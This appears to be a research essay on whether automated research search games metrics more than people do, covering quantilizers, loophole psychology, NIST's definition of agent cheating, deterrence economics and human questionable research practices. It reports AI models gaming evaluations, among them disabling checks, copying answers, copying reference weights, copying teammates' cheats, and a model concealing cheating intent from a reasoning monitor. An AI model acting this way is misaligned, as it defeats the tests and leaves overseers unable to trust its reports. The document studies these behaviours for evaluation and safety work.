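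To get this protection, the laboratory gives up the best proposal, and it has to choose how much of the score to sacrifice. Lowering f to 0.01 raises the average score, but also raises the limit on degenerate choices to 5%. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected score than quantilization.

*Another view of quantilizers*, a follow-up post, connects the method to Goodhart's law. A metric can be accurate on average over the proposals people make and still be very wrong about one they almost never make, such as the refuse-everything model, because such a rare proposal barely affects the average. A quantilizer relies on the metric only as far as this average accuracy justifies.

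### What the guarantee assumes

The bound allows up to 1/f times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If 3% of researchers' proposals depend on rerunning an experiment until the score comes out high, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 could choose such a proposal up to 30% of the time. Quantilizers therefore protect much better against exploits that researchers rarely propose than against common ones.

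The bound also covers only a single choice. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the reason is clear from the proof. If three successive steps each use f = 0.1, a particular sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it was among people. An automated search that builds on its own results for hundreds of rounds soon has no useful guarantee.

The guarantee also requires that the score not leave out unlimited benefits, although it may leave out harms. Otherwise, the trusted proposals could look harmless on average only because a few very good ones offset some very bad ones, and the quantilizer might drop the good ones. Carey proves that if the value the score leaves out has no limit in either direction, only copying the trusted distribution exactly gives any guarantee.

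Carey also tested the method on three games. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. An algorithm that maximized the score learned to lean until it fell over. Two people steered the robot by hand to provide 3,835 demonstrations, and the quantilizers learned to imitate those with the best scores. In all three games the quantilizers did better at the real task than the maximizing algorithm. In the hopping game, one of them also clearly beat a program that imitated all the demonstrations. In the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that program, so most of the benefit seems to have come from imitating people rather than from selecting their best-scoring demonstrations.

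A laboratory that wanted thousands of trusted proposals would probably get them from a language model, since people are slow and expensive. This is reasonable if the model proposes what people would. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents looking for ways to make models safer mostly settled on methods from the research literature. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them, 98% of the proposals used one published technique. But in a search of 1,600 proposals, the other 2% would be 32 proposals, and a single exploit among them could get the highest score.

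*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) also gives a theoretical reason to distrust imitations of people. In a new situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions the people would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. It should be especially slow to rule out simple actions. An optimizer can then search for those actions and make them common while staying close to the imitator.

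They tried this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. A strict limit kept the agent's behaviour close to Mixtral's own. In one version, the limit let the agent switch completely to a habit that Mixtral would show in only about one conversation in 22,000. The agent used most of this allowance to fall silent. When the teacher said nothing, the student often said nothing either, and the scoring program treated an empty reply as neutral and gave it half marks.

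Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly ignore remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitator but moved far from the people being imitated. They caution that their theorems concern an idealized imitator and that the experiment supports only parts of the theory. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it can't tell what a person would do, but nobody yet knows how to build one efficiently. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought.

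### Good sense or lack of time

The rival explanation is that people show restraint because they have too little time to try many things. On this view, their q is no lower than a program's, and only their n is smaller.

The two explanations predict different results when people and programs make the same number of attempts. If 100 researchers make 50 attempts each, about 39 of them should find an exploit if their q is 0.01, but only two or three should if it is 0.0005. The experimenter would have to examine every attempt as well as the final submissions, because a researcher might find an exploit and choose not to submit it.

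Even this test could mislead, because people don't choose experiments at random. They probably start with the ideas they find most plausible and work down from there. If the first exploit is 500th in that order, a researcher with time for 50 attempts won't reach it, but one with time for 1,600 will. This means q may rise as the search goes on. A better experiment would give people thousands of quick attempts. If exploits stayed rare throughout, good priors would be the likelier explanation. If they became as common as in an automated search of the same size, lack of time would be the likelier one.

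The experimenter could also ask researchers to list every way they can think of to raise the score, without running anything. Writing down an idea takes a few seconds, so lack of time could hardly explain a missing exploit. If the researchers listed exploits easily, their priors would not be preventing them from thinking of exploits, though those priors might still explain why nobody pursues them.

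Dubey and colleagues made a very simple game with a robot, a princess and extra rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Looking around would have taken the players very little time, so their assumption about the goal is a better explanation than lack of time. The experiment is still weak evidence about research. If these players were told to finish quickly, as those in the main experiment were, they had a reason not to explore. They also had no sign that there was anything to find, whereas a researcher who stumbles on an exploit sees the score go up.

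## The spirit of a benchmark as an unwritten rule

A plausibility prior can keep a researcher from thinking of an exploit. The spirit of a benchmark, meaning what its makers intended it to show, matters once a researcher has thought of an exploit that would work and has to decide whether to use it.

*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users want to get around rules, distinguishes the letter of a rule from its spirit. A company that buries serious risks in dense footnotes follows the letter of a disclosure rule but violates its spirit. A staff member who takes a wheelchair user through an emergency exit during a fire drill because the accessible route is blocked breaks the letter of a rule but respects its spirit. Both can happen with benchmarks. The chatbot that refuses everything obeys every written rule of the refusal benchmark, while a contestant who goes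 online to replace a damaged file may break a ban on internet access without affecting what the test measures.

### Why the rules have gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee takes time, and some of what they care about would be hard to prove in court. A contract with a house painter might give the rooms, the colour and the price without mentioning that the painter should keep paint off the windows. Custom supplies the missing term, and if the painter ignored it, a court would probably read it into the contract.

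Benchmark makers face the same difficulties and also rely on custom. Some researchers in law and AI have extended the theory of incomplete contracts to reward functions, the scores that AI systems learn to maximize. A reward function is also an incomplete contract, but no custom or court fills its gaps. An evolutionary algorithm receives only the written terms, while a language-model agent may also have learned some of the customs in training.

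Adding rules only partly prevents exploits. Most new rules address an exploit that somebody has already found, and the fix can create another, as happened when Krcah changed the score for jumping creatures. A broad rule such as "do not exploit the scoring" covers more cases, but it doesn't define exploiting, so contestants have to judge for themselves what violates the spirit of the benchmark.

### How people treat loopholes

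During the Russian revolution of 1917, officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block several thousand marching mill workers. The cavalry formed a blockade, then stayed still while the marchers ducked under the horses. *Loopholes*, a psychology paper that opens with this story, points out that the cavalry knew exactly what their officers meant.

By the usual definition, a person who exploits a loophole knows what the speaker wants. Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Humans*, describe a loophole as an intentional misunderstanding, in which the person understands the speaker's intent but acts on a less likely, still possible reading that suits their own goals.

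*Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) reports a survey of 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents said that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so before. For example, one child was told to do some reading and read one sentence. On average the behaviour began at age 5.6, peaked at 7.4 and tapered off at 9.3, although only 62 of the children had stopped.

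The decline doesn't seem to come from a lack of ability. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* describes a later study in which researchers asked children aged five to nine to invent loopholes on the spot. Their skill increased between five and seven, and by eight they could do it reliably. Children's use of loopholes therefore seems to decline soon after they become good at finding them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the ages for the decline come from parents' memories, and older children may hide their loopholes better or feel freer to refuse outright.

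Bridgers and colleagues also wrote nine stories in which a parent makes a request, each with three endings, and asked 55 adults to rate from 0 to 3 how much trouble the child would get into. The adults rated loopholes 0.65 points lower than open refusal. In a pilot with 20 children, one of the older children described the behaviour as "doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant". The later study presented similar stories to 108 children. Four-year-olds expected the same trouble for a loophole as for refusal, but children between five and eight expected less for a loophole.

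Adults expect a loophole to avoid only a little of the trouble that refusal would cause. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 180 people stories about requests. In one, a man is told by his housemate not to bounce a ball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. On a scale from 0 to 10, people expected a loophole to cause 4.3 points more trouble than compliance and 1.1 points less than refusal, so it avoided only about a fifth of the extra trouble that refusal would cause. Another 180 people read stories that involved a moral wrong. In one, a friend tells a man to put back a package he has stolen from a porch, and he returns it but takes a different one. In these stories, people expected a loophole to cause about as much trouble as refusal.

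Parece and colleagues also summarize a study by Hannikainen and others, in which participants judged that acts violating the spirit of a law but not its letter were legal but still blameworthy. Similarly, the organizers of a benchmark may have to accept an entry even though other contestants think less of whoever submitted it.

These experiments recorded what people predict and how they judge others, mostly among relatives, housemates and colleagues. They can't show how often researchers exploit loopholes, which separate evidence covers. But they make it unlikely that researchers leave obvious loopholes alone because they don't notice them. If children can invent loopholes at eight, an adult who knows that a benchmark counts only refusals can surely work out that refusing everything scores 100%. Technical exploits can be harder to notice. A researcher might miss the flaw in AlphaEvolve's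 numerical integration altogether, since it was much less obvious than the second meaning of "put the tablet down".

### Hard cases

Nobody would defend the chatbot that refuses everything, but experienced researchers can disagree about other ways to raise a score.

**Picking the best random seed.** A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the starting values of its weights. Suppose a researcher trains the same model with 20 seeds and reports the best result. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 20 will be about 0.9 points above the average, even though the method is no better. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the score is supposed to describe. A contest that asks for a single model can reasonably accept the best of 20 if the researcher chose it using separate data, but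 a paper that compares two training methods can't report the best of 20 for one and a single run for the other.

**Tuning on the public leaderboard.** Many contests publish scores on one part of the test data and decide the winner on the rest. The organizers expect contestants to learn from the public score, so whether tuning respects the benchmark's spirit depends on whether contestants learn which methods work or only what the answers are. In an extreme version, a contestant submits random answers to 10,000 public yes-or-no questions 1,000 times, reverses the answers in every submission that scored below half, and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers get about 60% right on the public questions, but the contestant has learned nothing about the subject and would still get only 50% by guessing on the hidden ones. At five submissions a day, this would take 200 days,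 so a submission limit can reduce how much a contest relies on contestants' restraint.

**Training on data that imitates the test.** A developer might train a model on 100,000 new mathematics problems written in the style of a benchmark, without copying any of its questions, much as students practise on past exams. If the improvement carries over to problems in a different style, the model has learned some mathematics; otherwise it has mostly learned the format. The benchmark score looks the same either way, and the developer may not know in advance which will happen.

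In a contest to detect tumours in scans, the files that show tumours might happen to be slightly larger than the others. A program that exploited this data leak by checking file sizes could win but would be useless in a hospital. If the organizers want a diagnostic tool, using the leak breaks the spirit of the contest. Yet once a few people use it, nobody else can win without it. A contestant who reports the leak does more for the contest's purpose than one who quietly declines to use it, because the organizers can then replace the data or at least discount the affected scores.

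Speedrunners compete to finish video games as fast as possible, and they often deal with disputed glitches by splitting the competition into categories. In many games, the "any%" category allows players to skip most of the game through glitches, while the "glitchless" category forbids this. A trick that shows skill in "any%" would disqualify a player in "glitchless", but everyone can tell what a time means because it is labeled with its category. Researchers could similarly label a score as the best of 20 seeds so that readers can judge it accordingly.

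The intentions of a benchmark's makers don't always settle such cases, because the makers may never have considered the question. Somebody then has to decide what the spirit of the benchmark will be, and that decision can change while people are competing.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reviews Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest in which contestants had ten minutes on eight powerful chips to train a small language model. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score measured how badly the model predicted unseen text, so lower was better. One entry kept training during the test. It learned from each passage only after its predictions for that passage had been scored, and it started afresh with each document. OpenAI accepted the method after careful review, though some people might say that a test should measure a finished model.

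In *Return to the Competition*, a contestant named Maio describes an entry that used an n-gram cache, a store of short text sequences that helps predict what comes next. The entry scored 0.96, compared with 1.22 for the contest's simple baseline. On March 27 the organizers retroactively banned such caches, and the entry lost its standing the same day Maio published an article about it. Maio called the decision a "rug pull". Even people who want to respect the spirit of a contest can't always tell what the organizers will allow.

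Most contestants used AI coding agents, which sometimes ignored the line between acceptable and unacceptable entries. OpenAI reports that when entries outside the guidelines scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied them and built on them. The contestants were partly responsible, because they could have stopped their agents. OpenAI received hundreds of entries on some days and had to build an automated system to flag doubtful ones for human review.

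### How NIST defines cheating

Counting violations requires a firmer definition than "against the spirit". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published one for AI agents. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman write that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluators want to measure and how they implemented the task, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement.

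CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* illustrates both. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a hacking exercise by copying the secret string that proves success from a published walkthrough. GPT-4o, an older model, was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server hang, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. Another model, o4-mini, was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but disabled the check instead.

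Successful cheating was uncommon on most of the benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced a solution in at least 4.8% of the logs from the test of known software flaws and at least 0.3% of those from the hacking exercises. On a test of bug fixing, the rates were at least 0.1% for solution contamination and at least 0.2% for grader gaming. The true rates may be higher because CAISI's search may have missed some cases.

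The definition doesn't require the model to break an explicit rule, and CAISI doesn't try to establish whether the model knew, or should have known, that its solution was unwelcome. NIST's *Background* explains that a score obtained through a loophole is misleading whatever the model understood, and is unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions, which will look worse. NIST regards a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue.

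Even with this definition, CAISI couldn't write down every way to cheat. It used language models to search the logs. According to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the models' instructions listed the known kinds of cheating for each benchmark and added a general "other" category. For anything in that category, the model had to rely on its own interpretation of the test's purpose. People then checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

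A definition based on intent gives different results. Murthy and colleagues say that calling a system a cheat for maximizing the score it was given is like calling a fallen bridge lazy. On their account, someone exploits a loophole only if they understand the intended meaning and then choose another. The cases in the following table come from CAISI's logs, but the logs don't show what the model understood, so what it understood is an assumption.

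| What the model does | CAISI's definition | Definition based on intent |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an answer left in a configuration file, believing it to be part of the task | Cheating | Not a loophole |
| Floods the server, knowing that the evaluators wanted it to use the flaw | Cheating | A loophole |
| Edits the tests to get a pass, but the grader restores them before scoring | Unclear, since the model hasn't solved anything this way | An attempt at a loophole |

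The last row matters because attempts were much more common than successes. On the hacking exercises, for example, every model tried to guess the secret string at least once, and none of the guesses worked. NIST calls this "unsuccessful cheating", although it defines cheating in terms of solving the task. Failed attempts don't distort a score, but they show what a model will try.

The UK AI Security Institute combines elements of both approaches. CyberScoop reports that the institute counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against explicit rules, and if the model takes it to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. The result therefore depends on the model's purpose and on how clearly the evaluators described the scope.

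CAISI's definition is better for deciding whether to trust a score. It is less useful for testing premise 3, that automated search lacks human constraints or gives them less weight, because by design it doesn't distinguish an agent that misunderstood the task from one that didn't care.

### Knowing a norm and being moved by it

A four-year-old who puts a tablet down on the table and keeps watching may have misunderstood and needs a clearer request, whereas a seven-year-old who does the same probably understood and needs a reason to comply.

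*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) lists four abilities that an agent needs to exploit a loophole on purpose. The agent has to represent its own goals, infer the other party's goals, recognize that the two conflict, and notice an ambiguity in the instruction. Deliberately exploiting a benchmark is therefore evidence that the agent knows something about the benchmark's spirit.

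Language models can describe norms that people follow without stating them. In *Language Models Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a model pairs of papers submitted to academic conferences and asked why one had received a higher review score. Without papers to look at, the model named conventional virtues such as theoretical rigour. After comparing the pairs, it put more weight on storytelling and on how well a paper connected itself to other research. Human reviewers seemed to reward these qualities in their scores but seldom mentioned them in their comments. A model that can describe such a norm won't necessarily follow it, and this norm may not deserve to be followed.

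One way to tell whether an agent misunderstands a request or just isn't motivated to follow it is to change the incentives and keep the request the same. An agent that doesn't understand the request should act on a misreading about as often whether or not it benefits, while one that understands but isn't motivated should do so mainly when it benefits. People expect the second pattern from one another. *Loopholes* reports that adults think others are most likely to exploit a loophole when their goals conflict with the speaker's and refusing would have bad consequences, and *Learning Loopholes* finds that children aged five to ten also expect more loopholes when goals conflict.

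Language models can show this pattern too. In the 2025 experiments, the system's operator gave a model instructions that conflicted with what a user wanted, and the user's request was ambiguous. Models selectively misread the request in a way that served the operator's instructions. Some models even describe their own conduct as cheating. The goal came from the operator, however, so a model that misread the user may have been obeying the operator at the user's expense. An agent told to maximize a benchmark score could be in the same position if it treats that instruction as more important than the benchmark's purpose.

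## Reputation and other costs of being caught

A researcher who doesn't much care about the spirit of a benchmark may still be too afraid of the consequences to use an exploit they have thought of. The standard economic model of this fear comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else.

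### When an exploit pays

Write g for the gain from an exploit, p for the chance that somebody detects it, and L for what the researcher then loses. If honest work counts as zero, the exploit pays when

g > p · L.

Suppose an exploit gains 1 and has a 5% chance of being detected. For a scientist who could lose a job, funding and the trust of colleagues, the loss if caught, L, might be 100. The expected loss is then 0.05 × 100 = 5, which exceeds the gain. For an AI research agent whose operator only discards the run, L might be 1. The expected loss is then 0.05, which leaves an expected net gain of 0.95.

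The exploit stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches g/L, which is 1% for the scientist but 100% for the agent. Even a reviewer who caught 99% of exploits would therefore not deter the agent. At a detection rate of 5%, the loss would have to be at least 20 times the gain to deter it.

Repetition widens the gap between the scientist's risk and the operator's. If each exploit has a 5% chance of being caught, a scientist who uses one in each of 14 papers has about a 51% chance of exposure (1 − 0.95¹⁴), and a single exposure can discredit the other 13 papers. If an operator starts 100 runs and every one uses an exploit, about five are caught. Catching those five doesn't discredit the other 95 unless the operator goes back and checks them.

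The 5% is invented, and the real figure for serious misconduct may be lower. About 2% of scientists admit in surveys to having falsified data, while journals retract less than 0.02% of papers for misconduct, so *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (Stern, Casadevall and colleagues, 2014) uses 1% as an illustration. At 1%, the scientist in the example only breaks even.

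But fabricated data are hard to spot. Someone would almost certainly notice the chatbot that refuses everything, so a loss of 2 would be more than enough to deter anyone from submitting it. Fear of exposure should therefore deter blatant exploits more than subtle ones, such as reporting the best of 20 random seeds without saying so.

### What exposure costs people

Most of the evidence about L comes from retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined how a retraction affects the author's earlier work. The study took 667 retracted papers, whose 1,737 authors had no other retractions, and traced about 45,000 earlier papers by the same people. It compared these with papers from the same field and year that had almost identical citation histories up to the retraction.

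When authors had not reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers later received 6.9% fewer citations a year than the matched papers. After five or more years the gap was 12.5%. Across an average of 26 earlier papers, this came to about 2.4 lost citations a year, close to the 2.9 that the retracted paper itself lost. Authors who reported their own errors had no significant loss of citations to earlier work, though their errors may also have been more innocent.

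Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) estimated that a retraction carries a 10% penalty for the author's other work, or 20% if the retraction involved misconduct. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* repeats these figures. It also reports that, among scientists with many retractions who were top-cited over their whole careers, fewer than half were still top-cited in the most recent year.

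A formal finding of misconduct does far more harm. Stern and colleagues studied researchers whom the US Office of Research Integrity had found guilty. Of 44 who had published in the three years before the finding, 24 published nothing in the three years after. In a broader search covering 35 researchers, the median fall in output was 91.8%. Funding from the National Institutes of Health to such researchers fell by 70.5% between the five years before the finding and the five years after. Some of this is formal punishment rather than lost reputation, since the office usually bars offenders from federal health contracts for a time. The study had no control group, and funding had begun to fall before the findings came out. A few of the researchers published as much as before.

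In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) found that authors with a retraction often leave scientific publishing, especially if they have little experience.

These studies measure what happens to people after exposure, but not how many others behaved well because they feared it. A career also raises the gain from an exploit as well as the loss. If one paper decides whether a young researcher gets a permanent job, g might be 10 instead of 1, and the exploit is worthwhile even with an L of 100. In Heesen's mathematical model, in *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science*, status attracts more status, so questionable practices can be worthwhile over a career even when they aren't for any single publication. In the model in Lacetera and Zirulia's *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (2011), star scientists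 are more likely than average ones to misbehave and less likely to get caught.

### What an agent could lose

An agent has no career that being caught could ruin. Its operator can restart it with no memory of the last run, or run many copies at once. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed a similar problem among people on the internet. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and either cooperate or take advantage of each other. Everyone can look up the record attached to a partner's name, but anyone can take a new name for free, so a cheat can return as an apparent newcomer.

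Cooperation can survive if established players treat all newcomers badly, because a good record is then worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than this. They suggest charging for new names or issuing each person one permanent name.

A laboratory could likewise keep one permanent record for each model, covering all its copies, since copies share the same weights and so probably the same tendencies. But the players in the theory behave well because they want good treatment later, and how people treat the next copy may not affect how an agent behaves in its current run.

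The laboratory could still use the record to decide to trust a model less after catching it once. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested similar reputation rules for AI merchants. One merchant had instructions to exploit the rules' tolerance for occasional complaints, but it lied too much and its reputation collapsed. Its reputation under a rule that counted every excess complaint was roughly half what it was under a rule that reacted only when complaints crossed a threshold.

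Disapproval from other agents looks less promising. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared people and language models in a game where players contribute tokens and can sometimes punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models' contributions at every size tested, although some models were far smaller than today's best. Anthropic also reports that agents have trouble treating one another as distinct, long-lived peers, which they would need to do for a colleague's opinion to matter to them.

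A laboratory that publishes a worthless method under its own name may damage its reputation, which gives it a reason to check its agents' work. This incentive restrains the agents only if the laboratory acts on it through instructions, review or training. The incentive may also be weak. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found that the citation penalty after a retraction fell on the authors mainly responsible and did not spread to their institution. When an agent has done the work, there may be no author mainly responsible for it.

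Penalties in training are closer to a real consequence, because they change the model. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common if it earns more reward than the alternatives. Suppose an undetected exploit gets a reward of 1, a detected one gets −L and an honest failure gets 0. With 5% detection, the exploit's average reward is 0.95 − 0.05L, which is negative if L is greater than 19. Training should then make the exploit rarer, whether or not the model has anything like a fear of being caught.

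However, an exploit that the detector always misses still earns a reward of 1 every time, so the penalty also rewards concealment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the model's written reasoning. Under strong optimization, the model kept reward hacking but stopped writing down its intention to cheat.

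### Threats with nothing behind them

A line in the instructions is much easier to add than a penalty in training. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a participant's one-week project that tested such a line on OpenAI's o3. The project repeated a task on which the evaluation organization METR had found very high rates of reward hacking. The model had to make a training script run faster while still producing almost the same weights as a reference model. The obvious exploit is to copy the reference weights and skip the training.

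With the original instructions, o3 hacked the task in all ten runs, as judged by another language model. Adding an instruction to train a model rather than just copy the reference made no difference. With the warning "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" in place of that instruction, o3 hacked three of ten runs and made apparently genuine attempts in the other seven.

If the sentence had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. But with ten runs, the true rate under the threat could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, and the project covered only one task, one model and one judge. No run used a sentence that forbade cheating without threatening anything, so the word "cheating" may have caused some of the difference.

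Nobody was going to carry out the threat to disqualify o3, and the model would have lost nothing if they had. The participant guesses that the threat made o3 treat the task as a contest with enforced rules instead of one to win by any means. If so, the threat led o3 to act as people do when rules are enforced, and it might stop working on a model that learned in training that such threats are empty.

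Threatening a fine can also reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 language models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to be certified. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and an uncertified one charged $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the instructions stated the requirement without a penalty, but only 34% of the time when they added an unlikely fine of $2,400. When the fine was likely and set at $7,200, compliance returned to 100%.

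The small fine equals the saving, so by Becker's reasoning it deters only if detection is certain. Mentioning the fine seems to have led some models to treat it as the price of breaking the rule. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Several models complied every time, with or without the small fine.

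### Rejected exploits in teams of agents

In human research, a public retraction also warns other researchers. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether anything similar happens among agents that can see one another's work. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant writing code just to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected". The figures below come from several separate experiments.

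| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

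The 33% that cheated did so before they had seen any example. Vaid traced this to the statement about acceptance. Lone agents that received the statement cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team members with an empty record and no statement.

Agents that saw a rejected cheat cheated no less than agents that saw no cheat at all, although they should have cheated less if visible rejection sustained a norm. When Vaid planted a cheat in the record and changed only its label, most agents copied it even when the label was "rejected". In the experiment with the AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results cheated. About the same share cheated with an empty record and the statement about acceptance, but the two set-ups differ, so it is unclear whether the rejected cheats encouraged cheating or merely failed to discourage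 it.

The deterrence model offers one possible reason why the label was such a weak deterrent. Where the labels were automatic, honest code also failed the faulty test and was labelled "rejected", so an agent that expected rejection for cheating had nothing to lose by cheating. A laboratory creates the same incentive when it discards dishonest runs and unsuccessful honest ones in the same way.

A rejected cheat also shows other agents how to cheat. Lone agents that saw a working cheat with no source or label cheated in 12 of 60 cases, compared with 4 of 60 without it. In the supplier experiment, by contrast, the forbidden option was already in plain view, so the models learned only about the risk from news of a punishment. When Okamoto and colleagues mentioned that another company had been fined, compliance by the model Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8% to 92%.

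Explicit objections reduced cheating more than labels did. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After a teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. The warned agents could still see how to cheat, so knowing the method wasn't enough to make them use it. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

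The effect of a bad example also depended on memory. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting an agent may prevent it from building a reputation, but it also removes most of the bad example's effect.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Models therefore differ in how much the group influences them, though the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' exploits far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. The experiments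 had no human comparison group, and people also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that reward hacking can bias a system towards assigning tasks to the agents that do it. If a laboratory bases an agent's standing on the same score that the agent is exploiting, cheating earns it a good reputation as well as a higher score.

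## How often human researchers game their own metrics

Premise 2 is that tacit constraints keep people from trying most degenerate solutions. Whether it holds depends on how often researchers exploit their own metrics. In many fields outside machine learning, the metric is statistical significance, and journals often won't publish a result that falls short of it.

### What researchers admit to

Questionable research practices are choices short of fraud that make results look better than they are, such as running five studies and reporting only the two that worked. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (2012), John, Loewenstein and Prelec emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and asked whether they had ever used any of nine such practices or falsified data. About 36% responded.

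People may lie about misconduct even in an anonymous survey. John and colleagues therefore told one group that they would donate to a charity of each respondent's choice, and would give more if the answers were more truthful. A formula estimated truthfulness from respondents' answers about themselves and their guesses about everyone else. The table gives this group's admissions for seven of the ten items. It also shows how the people who admitted each practice rated it, from 0 (not defensible) to 2 (defensible).

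| Practice | Admitted it | Defensibility |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's outcome measures | 66.5% | 1.84 |
| Looking at whether results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data | 58.0% | 1.79 |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 50.0% | 1.66 |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how that changed the results | 43.4% | 1.61 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 35.0% | 1.50 |
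| Rounding a result down to the threshold for significance | 23.3% | 1.68 |
| Falsifying data | 1.7% | 0.16 |

In this group, 94% of those who finished the survey admitted at least one practice. People who admitted a rare practice had usually also used the common ones. John and colleagues infer that psychologists roughly agree on which practices are worse, but differ widely in how bad a practice must be before they refuse to use it.

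*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch survey across every academic field, with complete answers from 6,813 researchers about the previous three years. Just over half (51.3%) said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices. An estimated 4.3% had fabricated data or results, 4.2% had falsified them, and 8.3% had done at least one of the two.

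For fabrication and falsification, the Dutch team used a randomized response method, which hides what any one person has done. In a simple version, each respondent secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and otherwise tells the truth. A "yes" then incriminates nobody. But if a share π of the group is guilty, the expected share of "yes" answers is

1/6 + (4/6) · π,

so if 20% answer "yes", the estimate of π is 5%.

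The Dutch figure of 51.3% overstates how often people game metrics, because some of the 11 practices, such as keeping poor notes or neglecting junior colleagues, are closer to carelessness. Practices that more clearly make a result look better were less common. About 17.5% of researchers often left valid negative studies unpublished, 17% often said too little about a study's flaws, and 14% often cited selectively to support their findings.

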